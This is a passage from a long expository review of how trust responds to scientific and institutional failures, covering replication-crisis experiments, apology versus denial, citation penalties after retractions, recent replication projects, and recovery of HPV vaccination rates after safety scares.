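| Explanation: people are hard to study (Wingen and colleagues) | Read no explanation | 96 and 94 | 0.03 | −0.27 to 0.32 |
| Explanation: questionable practices (Wingen and colleagues) | Read no explanation | 91 and 94 | −0.25 | −0.54 to 0.04 |
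| Reforms raised replication to 83 of 100 (Wingen and colleagues) | Read about 39 replications only | 90 and 98 | 0.15 | −0.14 to 0.44 |
| Video on the crisis and reforms (Methner and colleagues) | Saw video on the crisis only | 193 and 197 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.46 |

Although only the video had a statistically significant effect, the two sets of results may not conflict, because their intervals overlap heavily. If a reform message raises trust by 0.26 standard deviations, an experiment with about 95 people in each group will miss the effect roughly four times in ten. Methner and colleagues had twice as many people per group, so they may have detected the same kind of effect that the earlier studies were too small to establish. The video may also have worked better because it covered rules and professional norms as well as transparency, or because it was a video. Its viewers had volunteered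 for a scientific study, often in person, and were probably more interested in science than most people.

An effect of 0.26 is small. Methner and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.30 was the smallest effect that mattered, and their data cannot show whether the true effect is that large. They also did not include a group that heard nothing about the crisis, so although the longer video left people more trusting than the shorter one did, it may still have left them less trusting than they were when they arrived.

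Other experiments on open research have had mixed results. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) review them in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*. Openly shared data and materials raised trust in two large German samples, but follow-up work found less consistent effects. Badges marking a paper as transparent impressed students and academics more than the general public. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) describe an experiment in which people trusted psychology less after learning about proposed reforms. They may have been unpleasantly surprised that psychologists did not already work that way, or they may have thought the reforms too weak. They may also have reacted to the order of the text, which opened with the failures, while the comparison texts opened with the history of psychology.

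### Researchers who admit doubts

Individual researchers seem to gain more from promising reform than their discipline does. Altenmüller and colleagues had 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist about one of his old studies. In one version, he volunteered that the results were probably not quite right, because he now knew enough about methods to see weaknesses in the study. In another, he said he had no doubts. The interviewer then asked about the reforms under discussion in psychology, and he said he would adopt many, some or none of them.

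Admitting doubts slightly raised participants' ratings of his integrity and benevolence, and did not significantly change their ratings of his expertise. His attitude to reform mattered much more. Among people who had read that he had no doubts, his combined score for integrity and benevolence was 3.44 out of 6 if he refused the reforms, 4.65 if he promised some and 4.84 if he promised many. The difference between some and many was not significant. These results suggest that researchers can admit doubts without losing trust, but also that, until someone checks what has changed, a token promise of reform earns almost as much trust as a serious one.

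Comparing a psychologist with one who rejects reform in an interview can make the first look better than he otherwise would, so the researchers added neutral versions in a second study, with 365 people. A psychologist who admitted doubts scored 5.00 for integrity and benevolence, and one who did not raise the matter scored 4.79, a difference that could be due to chance. One who called his findings definite scored only 4.23, and people also thought him less competent and his future work less credible. Admitting doubts therefore did no harm, but most of the gap between admitting doubts and claiming certainty came from the damage done by overconfidence. A psychologist who promised to adopt the reforms scored 4.98, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused, so promising reform raised ratings and refusing it lowered them.

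Admitting a mistake can harm a reputation more than expressing doubt does. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment about a science blogger who corrected a post that overgeneralised from a study. Readers thought him more honest and better intentioned, but less expert, than a blogger who made no correction. Dr Romberg's admission implied that he had learned something since, whereas the blogger's mistake looked like carelessness that might happen again.

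Verasight polled 1,000 Americans for *Admitting past mistakes would build trust in public health* (2025), asking how the public health field could best build trust. The most popular answer, chosen by 35%, was acknowledging past missteps and changing practices, ahead of community partnerships at 23%. But the respondents were predicting their own reactions, and their preferred answer combined an admission with a change of practice. In the interviews with psychologists, the promise of change was what raised trust above the neutral level.

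### Apology and denial after an accusation

Dr Romberg volunteered his doubts about an honest study, but an organisation accused of deliberate wrongdoing has a harder choice between apologising and denying the accusation. Fuoli and colleagues studied this choice using Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. They had 282 students at Lund University read two realistic newspaper articles. The first article presented either weak or strong evidence. In the weak version, the investigation was still under way and the supposed recipients denied taking money. The strong version included a still from hidden-camera footage of an official accepting a bribe. In the second article, dated two days later, the company either apologised or firmly denied everything.

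With weak evidence, denial did better on every measure. Students rated Renergi's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers expected the stronger evidence, the footage, to reverse this result. It removed much of denial's advantage, but the company still scored higher for integrity after a denial (3.16 against 2.43) and slightly higher for benevolence. Students were about equally willing to rely on the company after either response.

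The footage did not settle the question for most students, who rated the strength of the evidence at only 4.84 out of 7. In the tax accountant experiments by Kim and colleagues, an official ruling of guilt removed the benefit of a denial. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes, who tend to trust their courts, may have assumed that a guilty company would not risk lying. The researchers measured trust only once, after the students read the company's response, so their results show which response left trust higher but not how much trust either response restored.

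Several earlier experiments found that apologies repaired a company's image better than denials. According to Fuoli and colleagues, most of them dealt with accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products, which raise doubts about competence more than integrity. The apologies also often included more than an admission of fault. In one experiment, the company's apology came with an offer to pay patients' medical bills, while its denial was shorter and less sympathetic. The studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, and their results broadly fit the prediction that apologizing works better after an error and denial works better after an alleged fraud.

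This would be dangerous advice for a guilty company. If Renergi did pay the bribes, the extra trust it gained by denying them was misplaced. Fuoli and colleagues say that companies should not lie, and worry that some will exploit findings like theirs. Their participants also received no later information that might have contradicted the company's statement.

### What people hear outside an experiment

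Nearly everyone in these studies learned about the scandal from the researchers, but outside an experiment most people never hear of it. Mede and colleagues analysed an August 2018 telephone survey of 1,008 people in Germany, carried out three years after the Open Science Collaboration published its results. Interviewers explained that scientists repeat studies to check them, and that some repetitions in biology, economics, medicine or psychology had recently given different results. More than 75% of respondents had not heard or read about this. The true share may be higher, since some people claim to recognise things they have never heard of.

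After an interviewer told them about failed replications, only 17.9% of respondents agreed that this showed one cannot trust science, while 80.4% agreed that errors and their correction are part of science. The introduction probably encouraged this view by presenting replication as a normal part of research, and the interviewers avoided the word "crisis". The survey did not measure whether anyone's trust had changed. Still, respondents who had already heard about failed replications were no more likely than others to say that science cannot be trusted, and they were more likely to accept errors as part of science. They also tended to have university degrees and more contact with science, so other people may react differently to the same news.

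At least one group reacted worse than the average suggests. Supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD agreed more strongly that failed replications show science cannot be trusted, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, after allowing for age, education and other differences. Similarly, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people with firm views on genetically modified food interpreted events to match those views. Someone who already regards scientists as a corrupt elite can take a failed replication as evidence for that belief.

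An experiment can detect a loss of trust that national polls miss, because only part of the public reads about a scandal. Suppose that news of a low replication rate lowers trust by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale among people who read it, as in the comparison between 39 and 61 successes, and that a quarter of the public reads it. Average trust then falls by about 0.08 points, which an ordinary survey would not detect. These numbers come from different countries and are only an illustration.

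Low exposure limits repair as well as damage. People who read a headline about failed replications will rarely watch an eleven-minute explanation of preregistration. In their first study, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded inattentive participants, dropping 105 of the 521 people who completed it for failing questions about whether Dr Romberg had criticised his work or planned reforms. This makes sense for learning how a message affects people who take it in, but a university press office would also have to count those who don't.

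When a famous scandal leads the news for weeks, by contrast, almost everyone is exposed to it, and experimental results may come closer to the effect on the public. But people then repeatedly hear many versions of the story, from critics as well as from the institution. None of these experiments tested an apology or a reform message against hostile coverage. They also measured trust within minutes, so their results can't show whether an effect faded by the following week or lasted for years.

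Longer teaching might have a different effect from a short text. Wingen and colleagues mention a study in which psychology students' attitudes to psychology stayed fairly stable after an hour-long lecture on the replication crisis. But those students had already chosen the subject, so they had more reason than most people to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### From stated trust to decisions

Reforms can earn warranted trust only if people can tell better research from worse. Some signals that scientists value mean little to outsiders. Wingen's dissertation also includes studies of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before other experts review them. Non-scientists trusted findings in preprints less than findings in reviewed journals, but only if they had first read a short explanation of the difference.

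Wiechert and colleagues asked 200 people with doctorates and 200 without to judge invented criminal cases. Each case included a summary of research on false memories that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. The researchers varied several signals at once: whether the study had about 10 or about 1,000 participants, whether it was preregistered, and whether it was a single new study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies.

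Both groups considered the larger studies more reliable. Preregistration did not affect either group's judgments, although it is one of the reforms that psychologists advertise most. Ignoring it may not be a mistake, since Wiechert and colleagues note that preregistered studies have not consistently replicated better than others in recent comparisons, and that a vague plan offers little protection against bias. People with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses above single studies, but the others did not distinguish between them. The public may therefore give a discipline little credit for spending ten years replicating its findings, unless somebody explains why replication matters.

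None of the signals changed participants' judgements of whether the suspect was guilty. Participants who said that a study of 1,000 people was more reliable than a study of ten gave the larger study no more weight when they judged the case. They read short summaries about imaginary suspects, with no lawyers or other jurors to argue about the evidence, so the result may not hold in a real court. But it shows that people can revise their opinion of research without changing a decision that depends on it.

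Altenmüller and colleagues asked readers of the interview with Dr Romberg whether they intended to register for a free account to read the rest. Willingness averaged about 2.1 out of 6 when he refused the reforms, and reached only 3.05 even when he had admitted his doubts and promised many reforms. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how much readers liked him.

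## How researchers treat work after retractions and failed replications

Scientists act on their opinion of a study when they decide whether to build on it, whereas members of the public seldom have to act on theirs. Because scientists cite the papers they use, citation databases show whose work they relied on each year, going back decades, without a survey. Economists have used these databases to measure how scientists respond when a journal retracts a colleague's paper.

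### What a retraction is and what a citation shows

A retraction withdraws a whole article, whereas a correction repairs part of it. Editors may retract an article on their own initiative or at the request of its authors or their employer. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) notes that some retraction notices explain the decision in detail while others are a single sentence long, so readers may not learn whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake. It puts the rate at roughly one retraction per 10,000 articles. The number of retractions has since grown, to more than 10,000 in 2023 according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. That year one publisher, Hindawi, began withdrawing over 8,000 articles. Yet journals had corrected only 21.5% of about 17,000 publications that readers had questioned on the website PubPeer.

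In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues classified 1,104 retractions of biomedical articles. About a third involved fake data, about a quarter involved mistakes, and another 8% involved results that could not be replicated. Most of the rest involved problems such as plagiarism or printing the same article twice, which need not make the findings wrong.

Citations are an imperfect sign of trust. A scientist may cite a paper to criticise it, or out of deference to a famous author. Scientists also leave papers out for tactical reasons. Azoulay and colleagues point out that authors can make their work look more original by not citing close predecessors, and that reviewers may be less likely to object if those predecessors resemble a retracted paper. Citations also fall when fewer people work on a topic, even if those who remain trust its literature as much as before. A drop in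 citations therefore shows that scientists rely on a paper less, but they may still believe it.

### Spillover to other people's work

Researchers cite a paper much less after it is retracted. Azoulay and colleagues compared retracted papers with the articles printed next to them in the same journal issue and found that citations to the retracted papers fell by 69%. The fall was 73% when the findings were clearly invalid, and 38% even when the reason for the retraction cast no doubt on them.

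To measure spillover, the researchers looked at papers on the same topics that were published before each retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. They found these papers with a tool in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical research, that identifies similar articles mainly by comparing subject keywords assigned by professional indexers. They again used neighbouring articles in the same issue for comparison. After a retraction, the related papers lost 5.7% of their citations relative to these neighbours. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it more likely that the retraction caused the difference.

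The loss in citations was small for each paper but grew from year to year. The data, which ran to 2011, showed "no evidence of recovery", so the recovery share was zero. Across a whole field, the loss came to about 75 citations. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell even more than publications did.

Scientists may have sensibly left these fields because they learned that the research was unpromising. They may also have feared for their own reputations, and so might have abandoned good ideas. Two frauds show the difference. Jan-Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, invented spectacular results about electronic devices made from organic materials, and later work suggests that the effect he reported is impossible in those materials. Woo-Suk Hwang, a South Korean biologist, falsely claimed in 2005 to have obtained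 stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Some researchers left the field, and South Korea cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years. But in 2007 a team at Harvard showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims offered useful insights into another way to produce such cells.

Azoulay and colleagues found signs that concern for reputation affects citations. Scientists at companies, who presumably care more about products than about academic standing, were as quick as academics to stop citing retracted papers, but they hardly reduced their citations to related papers. When a retraction clearly invalidated the findings, related papers lost citations if the cause was deliberate deception but not if it was an honest mistake. An invalid result is equally useless in both cases, so the extra loss looks like stigma. But scientists might also take fraud as a sign that nobody can get honest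 results in that field, or that more fakes remain undiscovered, and the data cannot rule this out.

*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports no spillover to related papers, co-authors or institutions. It identified related papers by citation links instead of keywords, which may explain the disagreement. Azoulay and colleagues found that papers citing the retracted article lost 14.8% of their citations, while papers it had cited gained 6.1%, apparently because scientists went back to older and safer work. An analysis that combined both groups could miss the effect.

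### Penalties for the authors

In 1987 the NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading researcher on cholesterol and heart disease, for serious misconduct in a published study. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH funding again, but he found a post at a hospital in the same city and was still doing research in 2014. A scandal can take away a scientist's funding, staff and collaborators, so citations to later papers might fall only because the papers got worse.

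Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger avoided this problem by studying papers that scientists had published before the scandal, whose quality could no longer change. They followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted and 759 who had published in the same journal issues without a retraction. They excluded papers on the same topic as the retracted one so the results would reflect the author's reputation and not the field's. The table compares their findings with those for other people's papers. Each figure is the fall in yearly citations relative to comparison papers.

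| Papers affected | All retractions | Fraud or misconduct | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other scientists' papers on the same topic | 5.7% | 7.8% | no loss |
| The author's own earlier papers on other topics | 10.7% | 17.6% | 8.2% |

Both rows fit the theory that people draw broader conclusions from dishonesty than from error. Honest mistakes still hurt authors somewhat, which makes sense because someone who mishandled one experiment may have mishandled others.

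Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger explain the citation losses with a Bayesian model much like the Food Testing Office example. The model predicts a slow recovery, but the losses grew over time and appeared permanent. This may be partly because scientists find papers through the reference lists of other papers. An article that is cited less becomes harder to find, which reduces its citations further, as in the sampling trap. The study cannot show whether scientists regained trust in an author's new work, because it deliberately excluded that work.

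The most eminent scientists, those in the top quarter for citations or funding, lost more than others after retractions for misconduct, but not after retractions for honest mistakes. The model also predicts this, because strong evidence of dishonesty does the most damage to people with the most reputation to lose. However, misconduct made up about the same share of retractions among eminent scientists as among others, so it was not especially strong evidence that someone was a poor scientist. Other scientists may have overreacted, or they may have heard more about scandals involving famous people.

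Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013) seem to contradict this in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, where they found that eminent co-authors lost few citations after misconduct. They compared people who had signed the same retracted paper, whereas Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger usually compared the senior scientist on one paper with the senior scientist on another. Only 24 of the 376 faculty members had been clearly identified as responsible or cleared of blame, and when a notice does not name a culprit, readers may blame the least known author. That would explain why junior authors suffer more than their seniors, but not why senior authors lost so much less in Jin and Jones's study than in the other.

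Authors can limit the damage from a retraction by reporting their own mistakes. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 667 retractions across all scientific disciplines and the earlier papers of 1,737 authors. It matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had a nearly identical citation history. When someone else exposed the problem, the author's earlier papers lost 4.7% of their yearly citations in the first two years and 12.5% from the fifth year onwards. When the authors reported it themselves, there was no significant loss.

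Scientists abandoned the retracted paper itself about equally whether or not its authors had reported the problem. Five or more years later, its citations were down 86.2% if they had and 81.5% if they had not. This is close to warranted trust, since an invalid finding is invalid whoever reports it, while volunteering the error reflects well on the author. However, authors with innocent explanations are probably more willing to come forward, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocuous. The result therefore does not show that a fraudster could escape the penalty by confessing.

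### When trust falls too little

Some scientists continue to rely on discredited work. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but that retracted papers still receive about two citations a year on average. Some of these citations may criticize the paper or discuss the scandal, but according to Lu and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that at least half of the citations after a retraction still accept the original claims.

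A failed replication is weaker evidence than a retraction, and no journal attaches a notice to the original paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the study, reports that the gap did not change after the replication results came out.

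The failed papers were already more popular before anyone tested them, perhaps because surprising claims attract attention and are also less likely to be true. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how scientists react to a failed replication. A better measure is whether citations change afterwards, but a sample of 80 papers could easily be too small to detect a modest change. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) examined a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average, and that the fall grew over time. The replications may not have caused the decline, since researchers may choose to test papers when they are most popular and interest is about to fade anyway.

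Even if failed replications caused the whole 14% fall, it is small compared with the 69% fall after a retraction. A smaller response to weaker evidence is reasonable, but some of the difference may come from how visible the bad news is and who delivers it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. Authors who admit this help others stop relying on the finding, and the evidence on self-reported retractions suggests that the admission need not damage their reputation.

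### Whether psychology became more reliable

Besides no longer citing some papers, many psychologists changed how they did research during the replication crisis. Three leading reformers, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), wrote that the crisis "appears to be ending" and that thousands of psychologists had accepted the need for better methods. But adopting new methods doesn't guarantee more reliable findings, and the largest test so far covers mostly the early years of reform.

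That test came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers examined papers published between 2009 and 2018. For the replication part, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) repeated studies from 164 papers in psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Other standards gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

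The 58 psychology papers in Tyner and colleagues' project had a success rate of no more than 49%. That is higher than the 36% the Open Science Collaboration found for psychology papers from 2008, but the two projects chose papers and claims differently, so the gap is weak evidence of progress. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates by publication year, but with about 16 papers per year across six disciplines, they could have detected only a large improvement.

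Other SCORE teams reanalysed the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The teams reproduced the published numbers at least approximately in 74% of the 143 papers they tested, and in 91% of those whose authors had shared both data and code. This may be partly because more careful authors are more willing to share, but sharing also lets others find mistakes. Many journals have since tightened their rules, so newer papers might do better, according to the Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the programme and promotes such reforms.

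Evidence on newer papers is more encouraging but less direct. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed*, Bogdan (2025) analysed the p-values in about 240,000 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Results just below that threshold, which replicate less often than stronger ones, have become less common in every branch of psychology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan also reports that the median social psychology study grew from 80–100 participants to about 250. On average, the most competitive journals used to publish weaker results than other journals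 and now publish stronger ones.

A shift in p-values does not prove that findings have become more reliable, because some of it could come from changes in the topics psychologists study. A direct test requires repeating recent studies. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 12 papers chosen at random from recent issues of leading journals. Ten of the papers replicated completely or mostly. The sample is so small that the true replication rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%, and leading journals may not represent the rest of the field.

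The team also found no clear case of p-hacking, which means exploiting choices in data collection or analysis to get a p-value below 0.05. If 40% of papers still depended on p-hacking and the team would recognise it, the chance of finding none among 12 papers would be about 0.2%. Data, materials and code were usually public.

Other habits had changed less. Seven of the 12 papers had preregistered plans, but only two followed them without undisclosed changes. Eight contained errors or imprecise descriptions, three of them serious. Seven exaggerated the importance of their findings at least slightly, for example by generalising too far or neglecting other explanations. Replication alone would not reveal this exaggeration, because a real finding can still be overstated. The journal *Psychological Science* now compares papers with their preregistrations and recalculates the statistics in many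 of them before publication, which should catch some of the errors and undisclosed changes.

Some critics consider even the older problems unsolved. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, a post on the blog Replication-Index, describes the crisis in social psychology as "far from over", partly because journals still publish more significant results than studies of ordinary size should produce. Tyner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 200 papers from across the social sciences, where about 90% of the results were significant. But their sample ended in 2018, so it doesn't show whether newer papers have the same problem.

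### A retracted success story

The most famous evidence that the reforms worked turned out to be unreliable. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings, using preregistration and large samples. UC Santa Barbara, one of the universities involved, called the result "an existence proof" that high replicability was possible. The Center for Open Science welcomed the paper in an article called *The reforms are working*.

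Two researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, then submitted a critique to the journal. According to Jessica's post on a statistics blog, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the critique led to an investigation of more than seven months, after which the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, although they said in the paper that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures after seeing the data and misstated what the project was originally designed to test.

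The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration and large samples improve research, but it does not show that they fail to do so. It also shows that a paper can claim to follow these reforms without doing so. Readers who treat the word "preregistered" as a guarantee will trust such a paper too much. Other scientists checked this paper's claim and the journal acted on what they found, but only after the paper had been celebrated as good news about the whole field.

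### What psychologists now expect

Psychologists seem only partly reassured. Clearer Thinking's *How much do academic psychologists trust academic psychology* reports a survey of 210 psychologists and psychologists in training. Nearly two-thirds said that there was still a replication crisis but that the field had made substantial progress, and nearly a third saw little progress. Their median estimate was that 55% of the past year's studies in leading journals would replicate, and their median figure for a healthy field was 75%. The organisers emailed more than 2,500 academics and also advertised the survey, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Clearer Thinking provides no comparable survey from before the crisis, so these answers show a remaining shortfall but not how much trust psychologists lost or regained.

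If the ten successes in 12 recent replications are typical, psychologists trust new work in leading journals too little. The 55% replication rate they expect is close to SCORE's result for papers from 2009 to 2018, so they may be basing their expectations on older research. They do distinguish between papers, expecting 70% of preregistered studies to replicate and only 40% of those with p-values just under 0.05. Experts can also predict which individual claims will replicate. In SCORE, two methods of pooling human forecasts correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes, while none of the three automated systems was consistently effective.

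Among respondents who had done research in the past ten years, 88% said they had changed their methods to make their work more rigorous, most often by preregistering studies. They also trusted themselves more than they trusted their colleagues. Their median estimate was that 72% of their own published studies would replicate, and 79% of their future ones, which is higher than the rate they considered healthy for the field.

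## Vaccination rates after safety scares

Vaccination records show whether parents act on official advice about their own children, much as citation records show what scientists rely on. When parents come to fear a vaccine, refusals start to appear in the records within months, and so does any later recovery.

A vaccination registry records whether people rely on health institutions, rather than whether they say they trust them, and it covers a whole population every year. In Denmark, general practitioners report each childhood vaccination to a national register, with the date and a personal identifier. Suppli, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*, used these records to follow 243,415 girls. A complete count has no sampling error, whereas a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points and can miss a small recovery.

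Vaccination rates can recover after a scare without anyone regaining trust. Parents decide about a vaccine when their child reaches the right age, so a different group of parents makes the decision each year. Coverage can therefore rise because new parents never heard of the scare, even if those who refused earlier still distrust the vaccine.

### HPV scares in four countries

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The HPV vaccine works best before people become sexually active, so most health services offer it in early adolescence. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies of scares about the vaccine. In all seven countries, investigators concluded that the vaccine had not caused the illnesses or deaths blamed on it. The coverage figures below give the percentage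 of eligible girls who had received at least one dose, and come from this study unless another source is named.

HPV vaccine coverage in Denmark was around 95% from 2009 to 2012. In 2013, newspapers began reporting serious side effects and questioning the motives of doctors who had promoted the vaccine. A television documentary in March 2015 featured young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill, and suggested that the authorities had not been open about its safety. Negative news articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015, and coverage fell to 47% in 2016.

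According to Bigaard and Franceschi (2020), in *Vaccination against HPV*, Danish doctors and officials first responded to fears about the HPV vaccine with facts about its safety, but many citizens thought the doctors and officials were arrogant. The national health authority then ran a campaign with the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association from May 2017 to February 2019. After interviewing mothers, who usually made the decision about vaccination, the organisers combined facts with personal stories from women who had had cervical cancer. Students monitored the campaign's Facebook page so that staff could answer questions quickly. HPV vaccine coverage reached 89% in 2024.

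In Ireland, HPV vaccine coverage was above 85% for the programme's first five years. In 2015, parents' groups began spreading claims of long-term harm, mainly on social media, which the health service did not then use. The groups also helped make a television documentary that was broadcast that December. Coverage fell to 55% in 2016. In 2017, about three dozen health and welfare organisations formed an alliance to promote the vaccine. Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer, became its best-known advocate. Schools began sending parents a leaflet months before vaccination, because parents had said they needed time to research the vaccine. Coverage was 73% in 2024.

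Japan began funding the HPV vaccine in 2010, and coverage reached 70–80% among girls aged 12 to 16. In March 2013, a leading newspaper reported that a teenage girl had difficulty walking and doing mathematics after her vaccination. Parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians formed a victims' group, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread through the media. A government committee examined the cases in May and found no sign of a safety problem. The government nevertheless stopped actively recommending the vaccine in June, and coverage fell below 1% within a year.

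The health ministry called this temporary, but it lasted until April 2022. *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan* (Takahashi, Ichimiya and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay partly to fear of lawsuits and disagreement among doctors, many of whom hesitated to recommend the vaccine. Each time the committee dismissed a link between the vaccine and the symptoms, hostile news reports discouraged the government from acting. Vaccination coverage had risen to 39% by 2024.

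Colombia had coverage above 90% in early 2014. That year, more than 500 girls in the small town of El Carmen de Bolívar developed symptoms such as fainting and shortness of breath. Rumours spread that the vaccine was the cause, and the number of cases grew as reporters, politicians and health officials visited the town. In February 2015, the national health institute concluded that the symptoms were psychological in origin, but coverage still fell to 6% in 2016. The government's response included training for health workers and public statements by scientific societies. In 2018, a cancer charity also started a communication project in one of the worst affected regions. Coverage reached 60% in 2024.

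The table gives the recovery share for each country, meaning the part of the loss that it had regained by 2024.

| Country | Scare began | Recovery effort began | Coverage before | Lowest coverage | Coverage in 2024 | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2013 | 2017 | 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% | 88% |
| Ireland | 2015 | 2017 | 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% | 60% |
| Japan | 2013 | 2022 | 75% | 0% (2015) | 39% | 52% |
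| Colombia | 2014 | 2015 | 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% | 64% |

These shares depend on uncertain baselines. The Japanese baseline is the midpoint of a range, while the Irish and Colombian ones are minimums, so the true shares for Ireland and Colombia are probably a little lower. If the Irish baseline were 90%, for example, Ireland's share would be 51%. Ellingson and colleagues also report a fall from 98% to 14% in Colombia, which implies a share of 55%. Suppli and colleagues put Danish coverage before the scare at about 90%, which would raise Denmark's share to 98%. Denmark recovered most on any of these figures, but the order of the other three is unclear.

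The lowest figure also depends on how old the girls were when they were counted. *Stronger responders* (Lübker and Lynge, 2018) reports that only 15% of Danish girls born in 2004 had completed the course by June 2017, but they were 12 or 13 and could still be vaccinated free of charge for several years. Bigaard and Franceschi report that 72% of girls born between 2002 and 2006 had completed it by 2020, and that 36,560 girls were vaccinated in 2019, although a typical year group has only about 33,000. Some parents who had refused or postponed the vaccine must therefore have changed their minds, so new families do not account for the whole Danish recovery.

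### Whether a faster response would have helped

Ellingson and colleagues advise health services to respond to a scare "within days not years". The experiences of Denmark and Japan seem to support this. Scares began in both countries in 2013 with similar reports of girls in chronic pain, but Denmark launched its campaign after four years, while Japan took almost nine years to resume recommending the vaccine.

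Japan's delay did harm. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage by year of birth, calculated from national figures. Among girls born in the financial years 1994 to 1999, 72% had received a first dose through the routine programme, compared with 4.6% of those born from 2000 to 2003. If the younger group had matched the older one, about 1.5 million more girls would have been vaccinated. A catch-up programme began in 2022, but some of these women had probably caught the virus by then. Ellingson and colleagues cite an estimate that the fall in vaccination will lead to about 5,000 additional deaths from cervical cancer.

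It is less clear whether the delay made it harder for trust to recover once the government acted. Yagi and colleagues calculated that Japanese coverage would level off at about 43% if girls of each age continued to get vaccinated at the 2022 rate. Danish coverage was much closer to its old level three years after the campaign began. Japan's long suspension may have given doubts time to harden, but the two governments' responses differed in more than speed. Danish authorities kept recommending the vaccine throughout the scare, while the Japanese government stopped, which gave parents another reason to worry. Denmark also ran a large campaign built on personal stories, while Japan relied mainly on leaflets and fact sheets.

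Colombia began its recovery effort within about a year and Ireland within two, yet both regained a smaller share of their losses than Denmark, which waited four years. Colombia's official investigation also cleared the vaccine before coverage reached its lowest point. None of the three countries responded within days, so their experience cannot show what such a fast response would have achieved.

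Brazil offers a closer comparison. In 2014, eleven girls in the state of São Paulo reported headaches, fainting and leg paralysis after vaccination. Specialists promptly investigated and found that the vaccine was not responsible, and the state had no lasting drop in coverage. Dozens of girls in the Amazon state of Acre reported similar symptoms that year, but the health ministry did not commission an investigation there until 2019. Coverage in Acre fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023, then rose to 46% in 2024, recovering 7% of the loss.

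The two states were in the same country and used the same vaccine in the same year, so comparing them gives better evidence that a fast response helps than comparing Denmark with Japan. But Acre also had more cases, and some doctors there claimed that the vaccine contained heavy metals. Many families rejected the psychological diagnosis, and years later some health workers still preferred not to recommend the vaccine. An earlier investigation might have prevented some of this, but two states are too few to show how much.

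A campaign that starts when vaccination coverage is near its lowest point can also look more effective than it was. Danish coverage was lowest in 2015 according to Bigaard and Franceschi, and in 2016 according to Ellingson and colleagues. Both dates precede the campaign, and coverage might have risen anyway as media attention faded. Suppli and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of HPV news and the number of vaccinations before July 2013, but after that date, months with more news had fewer vaccinations (correlation −0.52). This correlation accounts for about 27% of the month-to-month variation and does not prove that the news caused the decline.

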